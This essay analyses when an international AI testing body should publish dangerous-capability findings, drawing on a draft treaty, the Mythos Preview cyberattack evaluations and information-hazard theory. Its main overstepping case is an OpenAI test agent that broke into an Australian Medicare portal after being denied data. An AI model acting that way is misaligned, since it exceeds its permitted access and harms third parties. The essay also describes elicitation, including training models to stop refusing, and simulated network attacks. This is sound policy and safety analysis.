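# Publishing dangerous AI test findings: when an international body should tell the public

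## The proposal and the information at stake

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an AI model could contribute to mass harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies and a few government institutes already do this. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a draft international agreement under which an international body would also do this testing. The head of that body, the Director-General, could release the results to governments or to the public.

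Suppose the body's testers find that a model can work through most of the steps of a serious cyberattack. Hospitals, software companies and governments could use the details to prepare. An attacker could use many of the same details to repeat what the testers did. The company that built the model may also regard some of the details as trade secrets. The Director-General has to decide how much to disclose, if anything, and to whom. The draft agreement contains only one sentence on how to make that decision.

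### The draft agreement

MIRI published two versions of the proposal. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September 2025 as an online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft's writers warned that they were not policymakers and knew little international law. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a revised text that put the United States and China in charge.

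Both versions are meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence until people know how to do so safely. The drafters define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think that AI developers are not on track to make such a system safe, and that the halt might therefore have to last decades. Experts differ widely on how likely a catastrophe is, but the question of what to publish arises either way, because any body that tested capable models would collect findings that are both useful and sensitive.

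No state has adopted either version, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing. In a shorter 2026 conference version, they noted that tens of thousands of people had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but they still saw significant political obstacles.

The draft limits AI training by the amount of arithmetic involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would require neither. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP.

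Scher and colleagues estimate that 10²² FLOP would take about a week on sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The upper threshold is a hundred times higher, so the same chips would need about two years to reach it. That threshold is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

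Scher and colleagues would have preferred to set limits by capability, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years would produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. The agreement would ban most of the research behind this trend, which should slow it by an unknown amount. A model trained within every limit could therefore still be dangerous, and the body would need tests to find out.

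### Article XIII, paragraph by paragraph

Article XIII covers testing by a technical body, called the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) in the September version and the Coalition Technical Body in the November version. Under paragraph 1, this body may require evaluations of models produced by declared training within the permitted limits, and it chooses the methods. It first uses the results internally, to help it judge whether to revise the thresholds for training, the size of chip clusters that may go unmonitored, the methods for checking how people use chips, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

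Publication is one of several responses to an alarming result. The body can also order a pause in a training run, and if delay would be a security risk, the Director-General can change some of the limits immediately, for thirty days. These measures work well for a model that is still inside a monitored data centre, but much less well for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, many of them openly released, and concluded that it was not feasible to stop people from using the released ones. Read literally, paragraph 1 covers such an older model only if someone declares further training of it, although the accompanying notes on the article also mention old models that improve through new ways of prompting.

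Under paragraph 2, the technical body's own officials conduct the tests, either in the body's facilities or at monitored chip clusters. Officials of the Parties (the states that have joined) may learn which tests took place, and the body may provide a summary of the results. Both disclosures are optional, so a Party has no right under Article XIII even to the summary. A Party also cannot access a model it did not train unless the model's owner agrees. The body must take steps to keep sensitive information secure.

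Paragraph 3 allows the body to give "detailed information" to the Parties or to the public at large if the Director-General judges that doing so "may be necessary" to lower the risk that advanced AI wipes out humanity. This is a low bar. The paragraph does not require disclosure, so a Director-General who kept silent about a grave finding would not break any rule in it. It also does not define "detailed", set a timetable, or give the model's owner a chance to comment.

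Scher and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this power and Article X, which requires the body to protect commercial, industrial and state secrets. They respond briefly, pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which publishes detailed reports despite a confidentiality rule in its statute.

### What changed between September and November 2025

The September text of *Article XIII* has the same three paragraphs, and apart from the body's name only a few words differ. But the articles around it changed a great deal, which altered what the power to publish means in practice.

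*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the September text, gave every Party a vote in a general conference. A council of fifteen states, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, would supervise the agency. Under the November text, the council would start with only the United States and China, each with a veto over the technical body's decisions. The September text let a planned training run between the two thresholds go ahead if the agency had not responded within thirty days. The November text required American and Chinese inspectors at the site to both approve the run in writing.

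Under Article IV of the September version, the agency would keep what it knew about declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation. It would then give all Parties enough information to judge for themselves. Under the same article in the November version, the technical body routinely shares information about declared runs with the United States and China. Article X(4)(b), which has no counterpart in the September version, extends this to everything the body "receives or generates", including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results. The body may not filter or withhold anything from the two governments. Scher and colleagues argue that neither country would trust the agreement unless it could verify compliance through its own analysis.

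Under the September text, a Director-General who published would be making an exception to a general rule against disclosure, and the United States and China might learn something new along with everyone else. Under the November text, both governments would have the full results, including any findings about a company in the rival country, before the Director-General decided anything. The power in Article XIII(3) would then matter for the other Parties, companies, researchers, and the public.

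Articles X and XIII could conflict over copies of models. The technical body can ask for copies of a model during and after training. If those copies count as information that it "receives", Article X would require the body to share them with the US and Chinese governments, while Article XIII bars Parties from accessing models they did not train. Article XIII would probably prevail because it deals specifically with access to models. Both governments would still receive the test results in full.

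### How a capability test works

Testers usually begin with a threat model, an account of how someone could cause harm with a model's help and which steps that person would find hardest. They then build tasks that stand in for those steps. For cyberattacks, they can set up a copy of a company's network with known weaknesses and measure how far the model gets without help. In biology the real task would itself be dangerous, so testers rely more on questions about laboratory problems, or on trials in which one group of volunteers attempts a harmless substitute task with the model's help and another group attempts it with only the internet. The difference in performance between the groups is the model's "uplift".

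A test score means little without a comparison. A model that solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems is worrying if trained biologists solve 40%, but much less so if students with a search engine solve 70%. Testers therefore record how people, and often earlier models, do on the same tasks.

The result also depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to draw out the most a model can do. A model may refuse a dangerous request or answer it carelessly even though a determined user could get more from it. So testers rewrite the instructions, let the model run code or search a database, or train it briefly so that it stops refusing.

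They can also let a model try again. If it succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, this is about 88%. A model that fails nine times out of ten is therefore fairly dependable for someone who can make twenty attempts and recognise a success.

For this reason, a capability test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. A success, if the testers scored it properly, shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may show only that the testers did not find the right approach, and somebody else may find it later. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to follow progress in elicitation because a new way of prompting could make an old model do much better on a critical measure. A testing body also learns from a successful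 test how to make the model do the task, and this knowledge may be more sensitive than the fact that the model can do it.

### Five layers of a finding

A finding is easier to handle once its parts are separated. In a harmless example, a bakery sells a ginger biscuit and keeps the recipe secret, and testers want to know whether a model can work it out from the ingredients listed on the packet. The figures below are invented.

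| Layer | What it contains | In the biscuit example |
|---|---|---|
| The test took place | The subject of the test, and perhaps the model's name | Testers checked whether a model could work out a secret biscuit recipe |
| The headline result | The conclusion in a sentence or two | It could: tasters could not tell its biscuits from the originals in seven batches out of ten |
| The evidence | Scores, records of the attempts, comparisons with people | The tasting sheets for all ten batches, and the result for professional bakers, who managed two out of ten |
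| The method | Prompts, tools, further training, number of attempts | The instructions to the model, its database of flavourings, and a routine for proposing forty recipes and ranking them |
| Directly usable harmful detail | Output that someone could act on as it stands | The recipe |

The summary that Parties may receive under Article XIII(2) corresponds roughly to the first two layers. The "detailed information" in paragraph 3 could extend to any of the others, because the wording does not distinguish records of test results from instructions for producing what was tested.

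In practice the layers overlap. A full record of the model's attempts is evidence, but it also contains the prompts and quite possibly the recipe, so a publisher would have to edit it. The last layer also does not always enable the most harm, since the recipe gives away only one biscuit, while the method might work on every biscuit in the shop. Similarly, one working attack from a dangerous model may be useless once engineers have fixed the fault it relies on, but the procedure that produced it could produce others.

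The secrets also belong to different parties. The bakery owns the recipe, while the model's developer may want to protect details of how its system works or what each attempt costs to run. Those details would appear mostly in the evidence and the method. If the developer has not yet announced the model, competitors could learn something just from knowing that a test took place.

### Who tests models now

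The bodies that test models today mostly depend on the cooperation of the companies they examine. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes some of its results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, also works through such agreements. METR, a California non-profit that studies how well AI systems carry out long tasks by themselves, needs a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer can attach conditions. Open-weight models are an exception, because a tester can download them without asking. CAISI evaluated several of DeepSeek's models in 2025.

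Developers do much of the testing themselves and publish the results in documents usually called system cards. The law now requires some of this work. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them and document the results. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The AI Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself in certain circumstances. This power is probably the closest existing legal counterpart to Article XIII, but it covers only models on the European market. The technical body would have a right to test across all the Parties, and its Director-General could publish without the developer's consent.

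### Negotiations between governments

The United States and China, which would lead the coalition, have begun far more modest talks on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to discuss its risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, at a summit in Shenzhen, President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported his remarks alongside those of Canada's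 prime minister, Mark Carney, who said it was past time to develop international frameworks.

After the summit, Bessent stressed an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The measures in these reports do not include an international testing body. Scher and colleagues would reach their proposed agreement in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency between states. An exchange of testing practices would suit that first stage, but it would not give anyone the right to test another country's models or publish the results.

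## The case for telling the public

People can prepare only for dangers they know about. That is the simplest reason to publish a dangerous finding, but it does not explain why a confidential warning would be insufficient. The fuller argument has four premises:

1. Some people who could reduce the risk are outside the circle that receives confidential results.
2. They would act if someone told them.
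3. Private warnings to developers and governments sometimes go unheeded or arrive late.
4. People do not believe a bare warning, so the publisher has to include some evidence.

Publication would achieve nothing if everyone who could help already knew, or if outsiders would ignore the news. If private warnings always worked, they would achieve the same result with less exposure. If people believed warnings without supporting evidence, a one-sentence notice would be enough, and most of the difficulty over sensitive details would disappear.

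### People outside the confidential circle

One could object that the people who can act on a dangerous finding would already know about it. The developer can fix or withdraw its model, and the US and Chinese governments, which would receive the technical body's full results under the November text, can order the developer to stop. A hospital manager in Portugal can do none of these things, and if she needs to know something, her own government can tell her.

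This objection is weak for cyberattacks, because every organisation has to defend its own computers. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned that government action alone would not be enough and that criminals would attack ordinary companies of every size. Portugal's government might also have only a summary to pass on, or nothing at all.

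The objection is stronger for other dangers. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, some outsiders could help defend against it, such as vaccine researchers and companies that sell synthetic DNA, but most of the public could not. If a model might escape human control, hardly anyone outside the developer and a few governments could do anything directly. Everyone else would have to press their governments to intervene. The draft agreement is mainly about this last danger, so for its purposes the premise depends largely on whether public pressure works.

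Rival developers are also among those who aren't told when a finding is kept private. If one company's model gives criminals real help, a competitor's next model may do the same, and a competitor that knew this could add safeguards before release. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries on research priorities for AI safety, argues that rivals can share an interest in such warnings. A company or country that discovers a global risk of criminal misuse in a new system may want others to know, so that they can make sure someone deals with it. The paper compares this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety.

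The contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, as well as MIRI's Malo Bourgon, all in a personal capacity. They added that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. Their view therefore supports sharing the main result more than the method. It also supports rivals warning each other, which they could do confidentially, more directly than it supports telling the public.

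### What people did after the Mythos Preview test

A finding from April 2026 gives some evidence about whether outsiders act. On 7 April Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Cyber Security*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, the model could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". Anthropic therefore released it only to selected users, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

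The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported results from "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

These challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can involve dozens of steps across many machines. The institute had therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and let it use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) in each attempt.

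Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still making progress when it reached the token limit, so the institute expected that it would have done better with a higher limit.

The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary office systems that come first, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial ones. A month later the institute tested a newer version. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

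The institute's simulated networks in the April tests had no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. The institute could not say whether the model could break into well-defended ones.

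Officials reacted quickly, but some were reacting to Anthropic. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks and were taking precautions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell attributed the meeting to private discussions between Anthropic and the US government. The institute's report cannot have prompted the meeting, because it came out later.

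According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), the governor of the Bank of England also asked the developer, Anthropic, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Anthropic agreed to tell them about weaknesses that Mythos had found in that system's defences.

The institute had a clearer influence on the British government. On 15 April Kendall and Jarvis told business leaders that the institute had found Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had assessed before. They also quoted its estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were now doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. They asked companies to:

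- discuss cyber risk at board level;
- obtain certification under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic defences;
- sign up for a free service that warns of possible attacks.

The ministers also mentioned Anthropic's announcement and a recent one from OpenAI. More importantly, the institute is part of Kendall's department, so she could have learned the results even if the institute had published nothing. The letter therefore shows that a government test can lead to a public warning, but not that publishing the technical results made a difference.

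The influence is harder to trace after that. On 15 May (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026), the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) told financial firms to find and repair weaknesses faster. In the text on the FCA website, they did not mention Mythos or the institute, and said they did not intend to introduce new expectations.

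A Cyber Resilience Pledge went live on 22 April, with organisations promising steps much like those in the ministers' letter. However, the pledge formalised an earlier letter that a minister sent to large companies in October 2025, according to CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Just Had a Big Week* (2026). It did not originate with the Mythos results, though they may have helped to recruit signatories.

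All of this consists of meetings, letters and promises, and none of it shows how many companies installed an update they would otherwise have put off. Kendall and Jarvis admitted that the steps they recommended were the same ones that protect against traditional attacks, and a company that had neglected this advice before could easily neglect it again. But a board that has postponed security spending for years may change its mind when ministers tell it that the threat has grown. The events of April and May support a modest version of the premise, that officials and regulators act on such news and pass it on, but it is still unclear whether companies then become safer.

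Software maintainers have to know where a flaw is to fix it, and the institute's report did not identify flaws in any real product. They would have had to get those details from Anthropic or someone else with access to the model. A private message describing specific flaws would have been more useful to them than the public report.

### Private warnings that fail or arrive late

The US bank meeting shows that a private warning can reach the right people within a day, but the process can also be slow, as it was after a breach of an Australian government website. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model as an agent, having it research medical spending by itself. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system.

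Three accounts together give the sequence of events: The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
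| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach during a review of past tests and training |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency informs the national cyber security centre |
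| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| Late September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI recorded what had happened about 55 days after the breach, and the email came 29 days later, 84 days after the breach. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". At the hearing, Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was "better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

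However, the case does not fully fit the premise, because it involved an incident rather than a capability test result, and OpenAI sent the private warning rather than ignoring one. OpenAI also said it had found no sign that the agent had accessed patient records. A public announcement in August would have told everyone about a security flaw in a government website before the agency had fixed it. Above all, the longest delays were inside OpenAI, while nobody outside the company knew about the breach, so a Director-General with the power to publish could not have shortened them without first finding out about it.

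The days after 10 September are more relevant to a Director-General, because by then someone had sent a warning, which took nine days to get from a public inbox to the Prime Minister's office. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. A private warning would work better if it went to a named official and set a date after which others would be told. This approach fits with staged release.

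The technical body would have less need to publish if it could rely on developers to do so themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examined what twelve companies had promised in their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best commitment in the group on every criterion would have scored 54%.

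The scores for sharing test results varied even more, from 0% to 77%:

| Developer | Score for sharing test results | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Summaries for the public, and notice to an authority if a model needs more than a specified level of protection |
| OpenAI | 64% | Publication of the factors behind its decision for "major deployments", but no promise to alert others when a model reaches its "Critical" level |
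| Microsoft | 64% | Public information on a model's capabilities and limitations |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | An aim to inform governments in some serious cases, but no promise to publish results |

OpenAI's promise to publish applies to major deployments, so it might not cover a dangerous finding about an unreleased model. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

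All twelve companies scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings independently and without suppression. This is a serious gap, because testers such as METR depend on developers for access to unreleased models. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score. Companies can also change their commitments. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it replaced the promise with a statement that it "may" show them unredacted documents.

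California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. For now, the technical body could not assume that a developer would publish a bad result.

### Why a warning needs evidence

The bank meeting on 7 April is also the best counterexample to the claim that people do not believe warnings issued without evidence. The US Treasury acted on the day of Anthropic's announcement, before any independent tester had published a score. If a government will act on a company's word, an international body with a good reputation could perhaps issue a one-sentence warning and withhold the evidence.

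The US government had been talking to Anthropic in private, but most people had only the announcement. They had reason to be suspicious, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how powerful it is. According to *That Mythos moment*, an article by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, people disputed Anthropic's claims and governments wanted independent verification. The AI Security Institute was well placed to provide it, because it had been tracking the cyber skills of AI models since 2023 and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier ones.

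The details the institute published also let readers judge how worried to be, which a bare warning would not have done. Ten attempts is a small sample, so three successes could plausibly mean a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, if the attempts were independent. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a small company with nobody watching its systems had more reason for concern than a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

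Even so, most readers had neither the model nor the simulated network, so they could not repeat the test and had to trust that the institute had run it properly. Publishing evidence reduces how much trust readers need, and a body whose members include rival states would probably need to publish more of it than a national institute does.

The problem is harder in biology. Testers who say that a model could help someone make a biological weapon often withhold the questions they asked and the answers they received, because these might help an attacker. Critics complain that outsiders then cannot check the claim. They also argue that answering exam questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it.

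Uplift trials partly address this complaint. Song and colleagues note that some AI companies have already tested whether language models make people better at planning biological attacks. When a company publishes such a trial, it can report the number of volunteers, what the groups with and without the model could use, and how much their results differed, without printing any dangerous answers. Outsiders can then argue about the sample size or the choice of task, instead of having to accept or reject the company's conclusion as a whole.

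The trials have not settled the dispute. Building a working weapon takes much more than a convincing plan. Trials also take time, so developers may have released better models by the time the results appear. A failed test does not rule out a capability, so a published trial can provide stronger evidence for a warning than for an all-clear.

### The argument from consent

In the four premises, information is a means of reducing risk. A different argument is that people have a claim to know about a danger to their lives even if they can do nothing about it. A doctor tells a patient about an incurable illness partly because the patient may want to spend the remaining time differently. Their claim to know seems stronger when the danger comes from other people's choices. A company that exposes people to a risk for its own benefit arguably owes them at least an honest account of the risk.

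Consent requires a chance to refuse, and no individual can opt out of a catastrophe caused by a model on the other side of the world. Telling people about the risk therefore does not mean that they have agreed to it. Voters can still accept or reject a risk together, but only if they know about it. They might accept it in return for new medicines or faster economic growth, in which case disclosure would have respected their claim to a say without making anyone safer.

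The claim also has limits, because disclosure could endanger the people it is meant to respect. Residents below a cracked dam have a right to know about the crack, but they would not want the engineers to publish instructions for widening it. The argument from consent is therefore a strong reason to publish the main result but a much weaker reason to publish the method.

Article XIII(3) of the draft agreement gives this argument no weight, because its only test is whether release "may be necessary" to reduce the risk of human extinction. If that risk is certain to be the same whether the Director-General publishes the finding or stays silent, the public's interest in knowing counts for nothing, and the duty under Article X to protect secrets prevails.

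Taken literally, the clause also leaves out lesser dangers. The Mythos Preview results concerned attacks on company networks, and a Director-General who wanted to publish similar results would have to connect them to human extinction.

The phrase "may be necessary" is loose enough to allow publication in many cases. The Director-General could argue that an informed public would press governments to impose stricter limits, or that a result in cybersecurity was an early sign of something worse. But a Director-General whose real reason was that people deserved to know would have to present it as a prediction about risk, which others would find hard to check.

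The drafters could reasonably reply that almost any finding about a widely used model concerns a danger to the public. A general right to know would then override the secrecy rules most of the time, and states and companies might refuse to admit inspectors. A right to know only the main result would avoid much of this problem.

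## How a published finding can cause harm

Publishing only the main result of a test keeps the most sensitive details private, but even a bare result can help someone do harm. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He listed ways the truth can be dangerous but did not try to measure how common or serious they are.

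Four of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter for a test finding. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can fill in. Bostrom's example is using nuclear fission to make a bomb. He adds that a demonstration can have a similar effect, since people are more likely to copy something successfully once they know it is possible.

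An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and must work out which are worth pursuing, so a warning about the most dangerous ones shortens the search. A template hazard arises when people copy an example, such as the way a successful firm organises its work, without anyone giving them instructions.

Bostrom was not writing about tests of AI models, but his types correspond roughly to the five layers of a finding:

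| Layer | Main hazard | How it could help someone do harm |
|---|---|---|
| The test took place | Attention | It shows which dangers experts take seriously |
| The headline result | Attention and idea | It proves that a model can do the task, so others keep trying |
| The evidence | Idea and template | Records of the attempts show what failed and what a success looks like |
| The method | Idea and template | Others can copy the procedure, even without the exact prompts |
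| Directly usable harmful detail | Data | Someone can act on it as it stands |

Withholding a finding can also be dangerous. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A test report with one section blacked out could attract similar interest. Bostrom also thinks that the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because the benefits of the information far outweigh the risk.

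### Al-Qaeda's letter about chemical and biological weapons

The standard example of an attention hazard is a letter that Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote to its military commander, Mohammed Atef, on 15 April 1999. Zawahiri said the enemy had been thinking about chemical and biological weapons since before the First World War. Despite the danger of these weapons, he continued, al-Qaeda had noticed them only after "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, he wrote, by saying again and again how easily people could make them from available materials.

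The letter came from a computer that Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought in Afghanistan. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarised Cullison's account in *The Atlantic*, he paid $1,100 for two computers stolen from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Zawahiri had been the main user of one, which held nearly a thousand text documents.

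This is unusually good evidence of what an attacker was thinking. Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to flatter or mislead Western readers. He was also in a position to know, because he oversaw the group's biological and nuclear work.

But his claim cannot be literally true. Iraq had used chemical weapons on a large scale in the 1980s, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Zawahiri may have exaggerated al-Qaeda's ignorance to persuade Atef that the group had to catch up. Harmouch (2026) traces the group's weapons work to a longstanding ambition and notes that Osama bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. A group with that ambition would probably have considered biological weapons eventually.

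The letter therefore shows only that public warnings probably made one of al-Qaeda's leaders take these weapons more seriously, or do so earlier. It does not show that the warnings brought the group closer to a working weapon. Nor does it show that they did more harm than good, because they may also have led governments to improve their defences.

The detail about easily available materials is still useful to someone drafting an announcement, because it was the claim that the weapons were easy to make that drew Zawahiri's attention. A statement that a model makes some attack cheap and simple is therefore more likely to attract imitators than a statement that testers found a serious weakness in defences against it. An announcement about biological weapons in general would draw little new attention to them, because AI developers already say publicly that they test for them. More care is needed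 with a danger that nobody has discussed before.

### Who gains more from publication

Even if a published finding helps an attacker, it may help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked what determines which side benefits more. They were responding to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write plausible fake news. Critics argued that malicious people could easily build their own version and that defenders needed to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding it was pointless.

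Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that the critics had borrowed their arguments from computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. They argued that this practice makes sense only under certain conditions.

Publishing a finding most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Publication gives little to attackers who would soon have discovered the information or heard it from each other, or to people who could not use it even with help.

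Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups want to carry out a certain attack. Twenty can work out how by themselves, fifty could not manage it even with instructions, and the other thirty could do it only if the finding were published. If publication also leads 900 of 1,000 exposed companies to repair the weakness, those thirty groups have 100 targets left, but if no repair exists, they have all 1,000.

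Publishing a finding does not help defenders if they already know about the problem or if the information is useful only for attack. For example, the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium does not help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

Finally, defenders need a fix that works and that people will adopt. A software company can often write a repair in a few weeks and send it to users automatically. But when a researcher showed in 2003 how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors, the only complete fix was to stop using master keys. Building owners would have had to replace their locks by hand.

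Shevlane and Dafoe thought misuse of AI would often resemble the master-key case. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the phone. That trick works because people recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that habit. Automatic detection may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade it, and checking every call would be expensive and intrusive.

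They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They give no way to measure how much publication increases or reduces misuse, and they deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science. They also don't accept the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice suits a Director-General because each release would set a precedent for the next.

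### Open-weight models

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about research papers, which a reader can apply directly. To use a finding about an AI model, a reader also needs access to the model. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, for instance, most criminals who read about its skill at cyberattacks could not use the model.

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can respond to a published finding by retraining the model to refuse certain requests, blocking suspicious customers, or withdrawing the model altogether. It can apply each of these measures for every user at once, much as a website's owner can repair the site's code.

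None of this works for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Users can remove the model's refusals with further training and ignore any safer version. If the technical body published a method for eliciting a dangerous capability, it would keep working on those copies indefinitely. Open weights also widen the Goldilocks zone, because a group needs only enough skill to run a capable model and follow the method, not the money to train one.

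Publishing a simple attack method adds less risk when the model is open-weight, because anyone can experiment on the model and attackers are more likely to find the method by themselves. Defenders can experiment too. Neither point reduces the harm much if the testers' method is original and took months to develop.

When a model's weights are open, nobody can recall it, which strengthens the case for withholding the method. The case for publishing the headline result as a general warning also becomes stronger, because the remaining protections are outside the model, for instance in hospitals' computer systems or in the checks that companies make before selling synthetic DNA, and the people responsible for them have a greater need to know about the danger.

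### The dispute over transmissible bird flu

In 2011 the US government tried to publish a headline result in biology while withholding the method. The result concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infected people but had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. It did not spread easily from person to person, and scientists were unsure whether it could ever spread easily among mammals.

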